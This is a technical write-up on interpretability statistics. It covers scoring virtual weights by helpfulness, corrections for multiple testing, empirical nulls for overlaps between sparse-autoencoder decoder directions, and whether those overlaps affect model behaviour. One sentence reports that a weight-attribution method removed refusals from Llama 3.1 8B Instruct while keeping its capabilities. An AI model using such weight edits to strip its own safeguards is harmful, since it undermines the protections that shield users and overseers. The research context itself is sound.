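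Sorting by effectiveness works much better here. The top two continuations become "T" and "E", and the others near the top are also capital letters that make pronounceable words. The median weight from "IN" is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness is about 1/10,000 of the maximum. Squaring the weight accounts for only a factor of about nine, so most of the difference must come from how plausible each continuation is. Effectiveness also varies smoothly over ten orders of magnitude, with no gap to separate real connections from interference.

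### Features whose largest weights are helpful, and others

Large weights can be helpful. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights lead to the Chinese full stop and to tokens for the first bytes of Chinese characters. (The vocabulary is small, so the tokenizer splits most Chinese characters into bytes.) Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens such as "European" and "fran". Sorting this feature's weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

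A feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, is more difficult. Its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down, but the most harmful weights are still mixed in with helpful ones near the top because effectiveness doesn't depend on which token actually came next.

Another feature fires on line breaks inside blocks of code. A token's position in the text never supplies more than about 30% of the input this feature needs to fire. Its largest positive inputs in the Tokens→Features family do come from positions, which on their own would suggest that it detects where a token is. But position also reaches the feature through attention, and when one of these two inputs rises by 1, the other falls by about 0.99, so they nearly cancel.

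The most effective weights explain the feature better. The main ones are strong negative weights from whitespace tokens other than line breaks. Attention to earlier tokens such as "public" supplies most of the feature's input on both line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights stop the feature from firing on the other whitespace. A list of the largest positive weights would not show this.

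### Results from random samples

To see whether these examples are typical, the researchers drew two samples and estimated each weight's helpfulness over 1 billion tokens, about ten times as many as the model trained on.

The smaller sample has 1,111 weights from all six families. The researchers ranked weights by effectiveness and sampled more heavily near the extremes, where a uniform sample would contain very few. The sample is therefore useful for comparing weights at different levels of effectiveness, but its percentages don't describe the whole model. Ineffective weights had almost no helpfulness. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in every family the most effective weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Raw size separated helpful from harmful weights much less consistently.

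The larger sample has 7,765 weights drawn at random, about one in every 43,000. Mean helpfulness was positive for 47.6% of them and negative for about 39.7%, and the other 12.7% were dead. Pure noise around zero would also make about half of the live weights positive, so the confidence intervals are better evidence than these percentages. The share of weights that were clearly helpful, with an interval entirely above zero, was in the tens of percent, compared with about 2.5% expected from noise alone.

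Helpful weights also have much larger effects than harmful ones. In the random sample, the positive values add up to $1.44 \times 10^{-4}$ nats and the negative ones to $1.12 \times 10^{-5}$, about one-thirteenth as much. The researchers call the positive total the helpfulness mass, and estimate that 2.43% of all weights would account for 90% of it and 13.6% for 99%.

Even 2.43% of the expanded model is about 8 million weights, or 2.8 times the original number of parameters. The estimate is also rough, because it depends on about 189 sampled weights, and a sample this small could easily miss a few extremely helpful ones. If such weights exist, fewer than 2.43% would be enough.

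### Removing many weights at once

The researchers also removed weights in bulk, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text not used for training or scoring. The full model's loss on this text is 3.38 nats per token.

| Weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

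Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights lowers the typical probability of the correct token by only about 1%, and removing 85% lowers it by about 7%. Performance is much worse when only 1% of the weights remain, which leaves the expanded model with about as many weights as the original has parameters. Removing weights by effectiveness worked better than removing them by size at every density and in every family, except for negative Features→Logits weights.

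If 47.6% of the weights are helpful, keeping 30% of all weights removes at least a third of the helpful ones. Yet the loss rose by only 0.011 nats, so many weights that help on average must help very little.

The experiment identifies connections that a reader could ignore, but it does not show that one could shrink the original transformer in the same way. Ordinary pruning deletes parameters that a model can store and train independently. A virtual weight is a product of matrices, so no edit to the original parameters removes just one.

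### When is an effect large enough to matter?

With a billion tokens per estimate, even a negligible effect can have a confidence interval that excludes zero. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) calls it a common misconception that statistical significance is enough for a practical decision. It recommends choosing in advance a range of effects too small to matter, called the region of practical equivalence (ROPE).

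For the virtual weights, the region runs from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. A weight counts as positive if its confidence interval lies entirely above $\varepsilon$, negative if entirely below $-\varepsilon$, practically zero if entirely inside the region, and uncertain otherwise. The next table gives invented examples with $\varepsilon = 1.5$, in units of $10^{-8}$ nats.

| Confidence interval for helpfulness | Excludes zero? | Classification |
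|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | Yes | Positive |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Yes | Practically zero |
| 0.5 to 3 | Yes | Uncertain |
| −0.4 to 0.8 | No | Practically zero |
| −1 to 4 | No | Uncertain |

An ordinary significance test would not distinguish among the first three or between the last two, although only one of the last two is precise enough to rule out an effect that matters. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives essentially the same rule for Bayesian analysis, where the interval contains the most credible values of the effect. Turner, Wu and Batson use ordinary 95% confidence intervals instead.

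The difficult part is choosing $\varepsilon$. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) treats two classifiers as equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, but points out that no limits are uniquely correct and suggests showing how the results vary with the width. The virtual-weight study uses several widths, based on how much the model has learned. A model that gave all 4,096 tokens equal probability would have a loss of $\ln 4{,}096$, or 8.32 nats. The trained model's loss is 3.38, an improvement of 4.94 nats. Spread evenly over all the virtual weights, this comes to

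$$\frac{4.94}{331{,}350{,}016} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{nats per weight.}$$

Dividing the 4.94 nats by the number of weights in a single family gives stricter values, from $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ for QK to $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ for Features→Logits. The researchers also mark fixed fractions of the 4.94 nats, from a millionth to a ten-thousandth.

The helpfulness mass shows how much difference the yardstick makes. From the reported totals and shares, one can work out the average helpfulness of three groups in the random sample:

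| Group | Share of positive helpfulness | Average per weight (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Most helpful 2.43% | 90% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Next 11.2% | 9% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Other 34% with a positive mean | 1% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With a threshold of $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, the typical weight in the top group is well above the threshold, the middle group's average is almost equal to it, and the last group's average is about 27 times smaller. So most of the weights with positive mean helpfulness do too little to matter individually. But if the threshold were a millionth of the model's improvement, or $4.9 \times 10^{-6}$ nats, even the average weight in the top group would count as practically zero. The number of weights that matter therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which the data don't determine.

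An average over all tokens can also understate rare but important effects. If a weight saves 0.001 nats each time its source appears, and the source appears once in 100,000 tokens, the weight's average helpfulness is only $10^{-8}$ nats. That is below the yardstick, even though the weight might be essential for one unusual kind of text. Small effects can also add up. If the sample is representative, the last group contains about 113 million weights in the full model, with a combined helpfulness of about 0.06 nats.

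The ROPE does not correct for the number of weights tested, which is a separate problem.

### How far do the results extend?

The tests used one tiny model with a single layer. Connections in larger models can pass through many layers, and normalization makes their strength depend on the text. Even in this model, helpfulness took too much computation to calculate for every weight, and the researchers say that neither measure scales well to the largest models outside the families that target logits. They suggest developing approximations that need less computation, such as ERA and TWERA.

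Several of the transcoder's features also respond to more than one thing, and the attention heads probably mix functions too. The researchers kept the transcoder's error in the model but didn't score it, so the analysis leaves out part of what the MLP does. This problem doesn't affect the "utions" result, but results for weights that begin or end at a feature could change with a better transcoder.

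As in the toy model, effects measured one weight at a time may not add up. In the line-break feature, large positive and negative inputs from position nearly cancelled, so removing only the positive or only the negative inputs could do far more damage than removing both. Scaling the random sample up to the full model gives about 6.1 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm, for a net improvement of 5.7 nats, but all the weights together improve the loss by only about 4.9 nats. Sampling error could explain some of this gap.

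A method that scores weights jointly might therefore find a smaller useful set. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) pick a random number of components to keep at each training step and adjust the scores so that the highest-ranked components preserve the behaviour together. When they applied the method to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, restoring 1% of the weights to their values before fine-tuning removed its refusals while maintaining its capabilities. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that no scoring method would produce a much sparser version of their model, mainly because such a large share of its weights are helpful. But they measured helpfulness one weight at a time, so this evidence can't rule out a better joint selection.

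They are more hopeful about changing the units that the weights connect. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens that end words makes each of 1,000 tokens that begin words more likely. Expressing this rule with weights between individual tokens takes a million weights, and all of them are helpful, so no filter could shorten the description without discarding useful connections. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", the rule takes 2,001 weights: one from each ending token to the first unit, one between the two units, and one from the second unit to each beginning token.

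Other researchers look for better units in the parameters themselves, as Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) do in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Turner, Wu and Batson expect similar interference between these units, because they also have to communicate through the residual stream.

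## What goes wrong when millions of pairs are tested?

The running example has 134 million pairs, so about 134,000 pairs of unrelated directions would pass a cut-off of p < 0.001 by chance. An overlap of only 0.064 is enough to pass. Virtual weights raise the same problem, since even a tiny transformer can have hundreds of millions of them. Standard corrections for the number of tests work only if the null model is accurate far into its tail, where there is little data to check it against.

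### Limiting the number of false positives

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it below a chosen level by dividing that level by the number of tests. To keep it below 5% across 134 million pairs, each pair needs a p-value below $3.7 \times 10^{-10}$. Under the isotropic null, an overlap must exceed 0.128 to meet this threshold, or 0.130 in absolute value if strongly negative overlaps count too. Testing ten times as many pairs would raise the 0.128 cutoff only to 0.135, because the null distribution's tail falls steeply.

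Bonferroni's guarantee holds no matter how the tests depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Strong dependence can make the correction stricter than necessary. Under the isotropic null, it is only slightly stricter than necessary because large overlaps have little tendency to cluster, and the true error rate is about 4.9%.

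The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $k$ results, where $q$ is the chosen rate. In other words, it finds the most generous cut-off at which the number of pairs that chance would produce is at most a fraction $q$ of the number that actually pass.

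Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, compare the Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections on a cancer trial that measured 18 outcomes. Six outcomes had p-values below 0.05 and were reported as significant without correction. At the 5% level, Bonferroni keeps two of the six and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four.

The difference between Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg can be much larger in a dictionary. Suppose 10,000 related pairs each have an overlap of 0.10 and all the other pairs are random. Bonferroni would miss every related pair. With $q = 0.05$, Benjamini–Hochberg would lower the cut-off to 0.093 and find all 10,000, along with about 526 false positives. If only ten related pairs had an overlap of 0.10, Benjamini–Hochberg would miss them too, because about 101 random pairs would exceed 0.10.

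Benjamini and Yekutieli prove that the procedure works under a certain kind of positive dependence. Roughly, a high value for one chance result must never make high values less likely among the others. Overlaps between random directions don't quite meet this condition. If directions A and B have a large overlap, a third direction tends to be close to both or to neither, so it is less likely to be close to at least one.

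The same paper gives a version that works under any dependence between the tests, with $q$ divided by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. For 134 million pairs this sum is about 19.3, so a 5% rate becomes 0.26%. In the example with 10,000 related pairs, the stricter version would find none of them, because the 101 random pairs would make up 1% of the list, above the 0.26% limit. This seems needlessly strict for isotropic directions. Their overlaps are pairwise independent, so the number of false positives above 0.093 would be 526, give or take 23, and their share of the list would stay close to 5%.

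Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, complains that interpretability researchers often pick features that look meaningful or report correlations without any such correction. The paper instead uses knockoffs, artificial features that imitate the correlations among the real ones but have no connection to the label. A model predicts the label from the real and artificial features together. If a feature is irrelevant, its knockoff is as likely to be more useful for the prediction as less useful, so the number of knockoffs that are much more useful than their real counterparts estimates the number of false positives. Enkhbayar tested 512 features of Pythia-70M for a connection to the sentiment of film reviews and selected 129 at a false discovery rate of 10%.

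The guarantee requires knockoffs that match the joint distribution of the real features. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which fits SAE activations poorly because most of them are exactly zero. Enkhbayar also describes the other 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations, but that doesn't follow, because a relevant feature can fail the test when a similar feature already supplies the same information.

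If chance overlaps are symmetric around zero, about as many pairs should fall above 0.15 by chance as below −0.15. With 1,000 pairs above 0.15 and 80 below −0.15, about 8% of the 1,000 would be coincidences. This estimate is too high if some of the negative overlaps are real, and too low if a component shared by all the features shifts the overlaps upward.

### A slightly wrong null

All these calculations assume that the null distribution is correct. The next table shows how the Bonferroni cut-off in the running example performs if chance overlaps are normally distributed but more spread out than under the isotropic null.

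| True standard deviation ÷ assumed | Effective dimension | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2,304 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1.05 | 2,090 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1.10 | 1,904 | 1.5 | 77% |
| 1.25 | 1,475 | 57 | Nearly 100% |
| 2.02 | 562 | 160,000 | Nearly 100% |

An error of 10% in the standard deviation multiplies the number of false positives by about 30. At the usual single-test cut-off of 0.05, the same error would raise the false positive rate only from 5% to 6.7%. The effect grows with distance from the centre because the normal density depends on the square of that distance. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* also warns that a seemingly negligible error in the null can greatly change later results.

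The last row of the table uses the ratio from Nanda's 2023 SAE, in which the frequent features' overlaps had a variance of 0.002 instead of the 1/2,048 expected for isotropic directions. If unrelated pairs really have a variance of 0.002, a researcher who assumes 1/2,048 and sets a cut-off at five standard deviations will choose an overlap of 0.11. That is only 2.5 of the true standard deviations from zero, so the false positive rate is one in 148 instead of one in 3.5 million, about 24,000 times higher. Among the 21 million pairs of frequent features, the researcher would expect six false positives and get about 145,000.

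With the right null, an uncorrected cut-off of 0.001 would give only about 21,000 false positives. Roquain and Verzelen (2019) likewise point out in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* that using a wrong null can be worse than not correcting for the number of tests.

### Estimating the null from the data

With so many pairs, we can estimate the null from the dictionary itself. Bradley Efron developed this approach, called the empirical null, for studies that compare thousands of genes at once. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) assumes that each case is either null, with probability $p_0$, or non-null. If at least 90% are null and most non-null cases lie far from zero, the central peak of the histogram consists almost entirely of null cases, so its shape approximates the null distribution there.

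To apply this to a dictionary, we first multiply each overlap by $\sqrt{d}$ to get a z-value, which would have a standard deviation of 1 under the isotropic null. If the null is really normal with mean $\delta_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, then near zero the logarithm of the histogram follows a parabola:

$$\log f(z) \approx \text{constant} + \frac{\delta_0}{\sigma_0^2}\,z - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma_0^2}.$$

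Fitting a parabola to the centre therefore gives $\delta_0$ and $\sigma_0$, and its height gives $p_0$. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (Efron, 2007) also describes a second method, which treats every case within a fixed interval around zero as null and fits a truncated normal distribution to those cases.

The width of the central peak could help show what caused the excess variance in Nanda's SAE. The peak would still have a standard deviation close to 1 on the z scale if a small number of near-copies caused the excess, but about 2 if all the overlaps were more spread out.

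Once we have a null, we can calculate the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that a case with a particular z-value is null:

$$\text{fdr}(z) = \frac{p_0 f_0(z)}{f(z)}.$$

Here $f_0$ is the null density and $f$ is the density of all cases. In a prostate cancer study of 6,033 genes, Efron counted 17 genes with z-values between 3.1 and 3.3, where the null predicted 2.68. About 16% of those genes are therefore probably null.

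As an invented example, suppose the running example's central peak has a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 0.021. The fitted null would predict about 32 pairs with overlaps between 0.15 and 0.16. If the dictionary has 320 such pairs, about one in ten is a coincidence. The isotropic null would predict less than a thousandth of a pair in that range, so all 320 would wrongly seem certain not to be coincidences.

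The local rate also separates borderline pairs from strong ones, unlike a single rate for the whole list. In the prostate study, the local rate averaged about 10% across the 25 genes at the negative end of the list, but it was 20% at the cut-off and 1% for a gene well beyond it. Efron suggests reporting cases with a local rate of at most 20%.

A more accurate null can add discoveries as well as remove them. Efron applied Benjamini–Hochberg to two gene studies at a false discovery rate of 10%, using both the theoretical null and an empirical null estimated from the data. In a study comparing women with one breast cancer mutation to women with another, the theoretical null gave 107 discoveries and the empirical null gave none. In a study comparing men with and without HIV, the central peak of the test statistics was narrower than the theoretical null, and switching to the empirical null raised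 the number of discoveries from 22 to 180.

### When the empirical null fails

The method needs most of the pairs to be null. Roquain and Verzelen study a normal null whose mean and standard deviation are unknown. They prove that if the number of real effects is much larger than $n/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tests, no procedure can reliably perform as well as one that uses the true null. For 134 million pairs, $n/\log n$ is about 7 million, or 5% of the pairs. This figure is only a rough guide, because the result describes how the limit scales with $n$ and assumes independent tests.

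A trained dictionary could easily exceed this. If many weak correlations between features each add a small overlap, most pairs may have some real structure. That structure will widen the central peak and become part of the empirical null. Efron simulates a similar case where 90% of effects are small but not exactly zero and 10% are large, and testing against the empirical null still detects the large ones well. But a discovery then means that a pair stands out from the rest of the dictionary, and pairs that don't may still be related.

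Another problem is that the centre of a histogram describes typical pairs, while the cut-off is about six standard deviations away, so the fit has to be extrapolated. Suppose chance overlaps have a standard deviation of 0.04 for the 10% of pairs that join two frequent features and 0.02 for all the others. The parabola would give a standard deviation of 0.0204, and the Bonferroni cut-off would be 0.126. About 11,000 pairs of frequent features would then pass by chance.

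In this example, the researcher should estimate a separate null for pairs of frequent features. Efron (2008) notes in *Rejoinder* that testing all of an investigator's problems together isn't always right. Separate nulls also make the local rate fairer, since a pooled rate treats every pair with the same overlap as equally likely to be real.

An empirical null is also less precise than a known one. In Efron's simulations with 1,500 cases, using an empirical null made the standard errors of the estimated false discovery rate two or three times larger near the usual cut-off. In a large dictionary, random error in the null's estimated width should matter less than a null with the wrong shape or a bad mixture of features.

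### Pairs that share a feature

Under the isotropic null, the overlap of A with B carries no information about the overlap of A with C. This changes when directions crowd into some dimensions. In the notation used for effective dimension, a fixed direction $\mathbf{a}$ has an expected squared overlap of $\mathbf{a}^{\top}M\mathbf{a}$ with a random one. This equals $1/d$ for every $\mathbf{a}$ in the isotropic case. Otherwise it is higher for directions in crowded dimensions, and the covariance between two squared overlaps that share $\mathbf{a}$ is

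$$\operatorname{Cov}\big[(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b})^2, (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c})^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(\mathbf{a}^{\top}M\mathbf{a}).$$

When decoder directions cluster, a large overlap between directions A and B is partly a sign that A lies in a crowded region, so a large overlap between A and C is also more likely. Real dictionaries seem to have this problem. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that SAE features are not spread isotropically and that the eigenvalues of their distribution follow a power law, steepest in the middle layers.

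Suppose 100 features in the running example each have a component of 0.4 along one shared axis and are otherwise random. Any two of them overlap by about 0.16, so roughly 4,800 of their 4,950 pairs would pass the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.128. Reporting 4,800 separate relationships would be misleading, because one shared axis explains them all.

Averages over pairs have a similar problem. If differences between features account for only 1% of the variance in a pairwise score, treating the 134 million pairs as independent makes the standard error of the average about 13 times too small. The remedy, as with pairs of seeds, is to resample the individual features instead of the pairs.

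Dependence can also make the false discovery rate misleading for a single study. Efron ran 1,000 simulations, each with 3,000 correlated tests, 300 real effects and a target rate of 10%. On average, 9.1% of the discoveries were false, but this share averaged 3% in the 5% of simulations with the narrowest histograms and 29% in the 5% with the widest. The width of a study's own histogram therefore gives some warning that its share of false discoveries may be far from the target.

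### Comparing the best of many with single pairs

A researcher who reports the highest of many overlaps should compare it with the highest of equally many random overlaps. Suppose each of two concepts has five features, giving 25 feature pairs. For isotropic random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the highest of 25 overlaps averages 0.041, while the overlap of a single random pair averages zero. If a researcher took the highest overlap for each of 20 pairs of concepts and compared the average with that of 20 single random pairs, the difference would be nearly eight standard errors even if the concepts' features were unrelated.

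A 2025 LessWrong forum post tests whether features with opposite meanings, such as happy and sad, point in opposite directions. It uses 20 antonym pairs, chosen using automatic descriptions of features in the Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Some concepts have several features, so the post records the highest, lowest and average overlap across all combinations. The baseline is the highest, lowest and average overlap of 20 randomly chosen feature pairs.

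The highest and lowest overlaps for antonyms can't be fairly compared with the random ones, because the antonyms had more chances to produce an extreme value. The post's negative conclusion doesn't depend on this error, which would make antonyms look more related than they are. The post's main evidence is that the average overlap of antonyms was close to the random average, and extra combinations don't bias an average.

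The baseline of 20 random pairs is still too small for judging individual pairs. The post mentions that some antonyms had unusually large overlaps, but 20 pairs can't show whether an overlap is a one-in-a-thousand event. Millions of random pairs could have been drawn from the same dictionary with very little computation. They would also have been a better null than isotropic directions, because they reflect any crowding among the dictionary's directions.

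A search for the most extreme pairs in each dictionary found overlaps as high as 0.92 and as low as −0.99 at layer 10. Because the search covered 134 million pairs, the right comparison is with the extremes of 134 million isotropic overlaps. The highest of these would typically be about 0.12, compared with about 0.04 for the highest of 20. Both observed overlaps are far more extreme than isotropic chance can explain.

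The random baseline in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* runs the same search as the real method, with the same number of candidates for each feature, and differs only in drawing those candidates at random instead of by decoder similarity. Matching the baseline's search and number of candidates to the real method's is a good general rule for any result that involves a search.

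### Explaining the most extreme pairs

After finding the most extreme pairs, researchers tend to read the texts that activate them and look for a connection. People are good at finding connections, even between unrelated things. If a reader can find a plausible link in 10% of unrelated pairs, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one among 20 such pairs. The texts and pairs that suggested an explanation can't also test it fairly. A fairer test is to write the explanation down, then check whether it predicts activations on new text better than explanations of ordinary pairs do.

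Failing to find a connection between two features is not conclusive either. In the antonym study, the most opposed pair at layer 10 was a feature for "Great" in phrases and titles and a feature for questions and conversions about measurements. The study concluded that features pointing in opposite directions are usually unrelated in meaning. But *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* finds that features that activate very often tend to form opposite pairs, and that each pair reconstructs one direction in the residual stream. The pairs in the antonym study could be of this kind, and short automatic descriptions might not show it. A good first step would be to check how often these features activate.

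Extreme values also tend to shrink when someone repeats a study. In one of Efron's simulations, the best estimate for a real effect observed at −6 was −4.5. He also expected a repeat of the prostate study to produce a list of about 50 genes that barely overlapped with the first. The overlaps in one dictionary have no measurement error, but they partly depend on the random seed, so the most extreme pairs may be less extreme in an SAE trained with a different one.

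Replicating a pair is difficult because many features don't reappear in other SAEs. If each feature in a pair has a 75% chance of reappearing, independently of the other, both will reappear only about 56% of the time, so a missing pair is weak evidence that the overlap was a coincidence. Losing such a pair may not matter much, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns in text and have little individual effect on the model.

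### Too few random draws

An isotropic null has an exact formula for small p-values. Other nulls usually require simulation, and the number of draws limits how small a p-value one can estimate. If none of 1,000 random pairs reaches an observed overlap, the true p-value could still be as high as about 0.003. At that rate, about 400,000 of the 134 million pairs would reach it by chance. To avoid reporting a p-value of zero, it is standard to add one to both the number of random results that reach the observed value and the number of draws.

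One random dictionary provides 134 million overlaps, enough to estimate tail probabilities down to about $10^{-7}$, where we would expect 13 overlaps above the cut-off. We would expect only 0.05 above the Bonferroni cut-off, so we would need about 2,000 random dictionaries to see 100. It is better to record only the largest overlap in each random dictionary. The 95th percentile of those values directly estimates the family-wise cut-off. With 1,000 dictionaries, 50 values lie above it, which is enough for a fairly stable estimate. This method also accounts for dependence between pairs, because each random dictionary contains the same kind of dependence.

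Drawing more random samples does not correct an unsuitable null model. Efron describes a set of 15 related genes whose average z-value seemed high. Only one of 500 random selections of 15 genes had a higher average, giving a p-value of 0.002. Because this estimate rests on a single selection, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.011. Shuffling the patients instead gave a p-value of 0.048, because that method kept the correlations between the genes. A million random selections would have made the 0.002 estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 0.048.

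### A procedure for one dictionary

These steps apply the ideas above to a trained dictionary, with numbers from the running example.

1. Before looking at the overlaps, decide whether negative ones count and choose an error rate. Remove dead features and scale every direction to length one. List pairs with overlaps above 0.95 as near-copies, and keep one feature from each group so that the copies don't multiply later discoveries.
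2. Calculate every overlap, save a fine histogram, and keep a list of the most extreme pairs. Do the same for one isotropic random dictionary with the same number of directions and dimensions.
3. Fit a parabola to the logarithm of the central peak and compare its standard deviation with $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.021. Repeat this for rare and frequent features separately, and for pairs that join one of each.
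4. If all the widths and shapes agree with the isotropic null, use the exact formula. If they don't, simulate covariance-matched dictionaries, keeping the groups separate if their widths differ, and check that they reproduce the central peaks. If this also fails, use an empirical null for each group, and treat its very small p-values as rough.
5. To make claims about individual pairs, use the 95th percentile of the largest overlap in 1,000 null dictionaries as the cut-off. To make a longer list for further study, use Benjamini–Hochberg, and report the expected number of chance pairs beside the number found.
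6. Repeat the test with the null 10% wider. Roquain and Verzelen similarly recommend checking how stable the discoveries are across the plausible nulls. Mark any pairs that disappear as uncertain.
7. Count how many different features the surviving pairs contain. Then remove the main axis that these features share, rescale the directions, and recalculate their overlaps. If most of the pairs disappear, report one shared axis instead of many separate relationships.
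8. Write an explanation for each pair of interest and test it on new text. Mix in control pairs with ordinary overlaps and similar firing rates, and hide from the person or model judging the explanations which pairs are controls.
9. Train another SAE from an independent random seed. Among the pairs whose features both reappear, check how many still exceed the cut-off, and report separately how many pairs could not be tested because a feature was missing.

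## Does an overlap above chance affect what the model does?

Suppose two decoder directions in GPT-2 Small overlap by 0.3. In 768 dimensions this is more than eight standard deviations above isotropic chance, so the overlap would remain significant after any standard correction for multiple testing. The directions are clearly closer than independent random ones would be. This alone does not show that the two features fire on the same inputs, that they mean similar things, or that changing one affects behaviour attributed to the other.

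The encoder determines when a feature fires, the texts where it fires determine what it means, and its effects depend on the later layers that use it. An overlap between decoder directions therefore doesn't establish any of these. Zhang and Wang note that a dictionary could meet all their criteria for a good one, including low decoder redundancy, and still be a poor guide to what causes the model's behavior, because later layers may not use its features in a given context.

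### Firing on the same inputs

The best evidence that overlapping features fire together comes from Leask and colleagues, who paired features from two GPT-2 Small SAEs, one with 768 features and the other with 1,536. For pairs with decoder overlaps above 0.5, they found an R² of 0.87 between overlap and activation similarity. One pair with an overlap of 0.99 fired strongly on the same inputs and promoted similar next tokens. They wanted to use decoder overlap as a substitute for activation similarity because it takes less compute, and the result supports that use at the high overlaps where they swapped features between SAEs.

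It is much weaker evidence about most of the 1.18 million pairs that these two dictionaries form, because few of them have overlaps near 0.5. A high coefficient of determination partly reflects a wide range of overlaps. Assuming the overlaps above 0.5 are spread evenly up to 1, the coefficient would drop from 0.87 to about 0.30 if the same line and scatter applied to pairs whose overlaps varied only as much as random ones do in 768 dimensions. The line also can't continue unchanged over the full range of overlaps, because decoder overlaps can be negative and activation similarity can't.

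In one of the paper's examples, the larger SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE overlapped with it by about 0.3. This is well above the 0.11 that the best of 768 random directions would typically reach, but the neighbours did not substitute for the feature. On inputs where the feature was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern on average across the 657 features that had no close match.

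These comparisons also involve two separate SAEs that reconstruct the same activations, so similar directions are likely to be useful at the same time. Within one SAE, activating two similar features is often redundant, and the pressure towards sparsity discourages it. This fits the finding in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that features with close neighbours have encoder vectors that are less similar to their decoder directions. Two features in the same SAE could therefore overlap strongly but seldom fire together.

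Matching features between two dictionaries by their encoder vectors can give different pairs than matching them by their decoder directions. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) used each method separately to match Gemma Scope features to those of an SAE trained on a specific domain. Most features with a high decoder similarity also had a high encoder similarity, but a smaller group matched one feature by decoder and a different one by encoder.

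An overlap can come from features that fire together less often than they would by chance. In the toy model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, negative correlations also led to mixed directions, while independent features did not mix. An overlap may therefore be evidence of some statistical relationship between features, but it doesn't show that they fire together.

### Having similar meanings

Very close neighbours often have related meanings. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, starts from a feature for historical events that harmed humanity and finds the 36 most similar features across three dictionaries. A language model's descriptions of them share a clear theme of wars, pandemics and other disasters. But the paper warns that cosine similarity does not measure semantic similarity directly. The example also covers only the nearest neighbours of one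 chosen feature, so it can't show how often features with an ordinary above-chance overlap have related meanings.

Some feature pairs with overlaps well above chance have quite different descriptions. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and matched their features one to one. In one Gemma 2 2B pair with a mean encoder and decoder similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other to mathematical expressions, code and formatting symbols. A pair with a similarity between 0.8 and 1 had almost identical descriptions, both about comparative words such as those followed by "than". These are selected examples, but the medical pair shows that an overlap of around 0.5 doesn't guarantee a shared meaning.

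In a larger test, Gong et al. collected 459,229 feature pairs with decoder overlaps above 0.4 and similar counterparts in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, but whose automatic descriptions seemed unrelated. They then used two language models to search for a less obvious link, such as a common cause or situation. At least one model found a plausible link in only 27.7% of the pairs.

That percentage is hard to interpret alone, because a language model can probably find some link between many random pairs. In a second test, the researchers matched each of 3,800 high-overlap pairs with a control pair that had equally dissimilar descriptions but a much lower overlap, then asked a language model which pair was more related. It chose the high-overlap pair 64.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Decoder overlap therefore seems to carry a little information about meaning that the descriptions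 miss, but not enough to show whether a particular pair is related.

### When a close match has no effect

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 audit, intervenes on matched features in a toy network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into eight dimensions, representing 22 and dropping the ten least important. The audit trains TopK SAEs with 128 directions on the compressed activations. It matches each true feature to its closest decoder direction, ignoring sign, and counts the match as a recovery if the cosine similarity is at least 0.90.

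For each match, the audit activates one true feature by itself, removes the matched SAE feature, and measures the drop in the network's output for the true feature. It divides this drop by the average change in the other outputs to get a ratio called specificity. A high ratio means that removing the SAE feature affects the true feature's output much more than the others.

The median specificity was 169 for a good SAE with four features active at a time, and zero for a deliberately poor one with 13 active. Across both SAEs, the correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of specificity was 0.657, so similarity accounted for about 43% of the variation. Closer matches tended to have more specific effects, but there were many exceptions.

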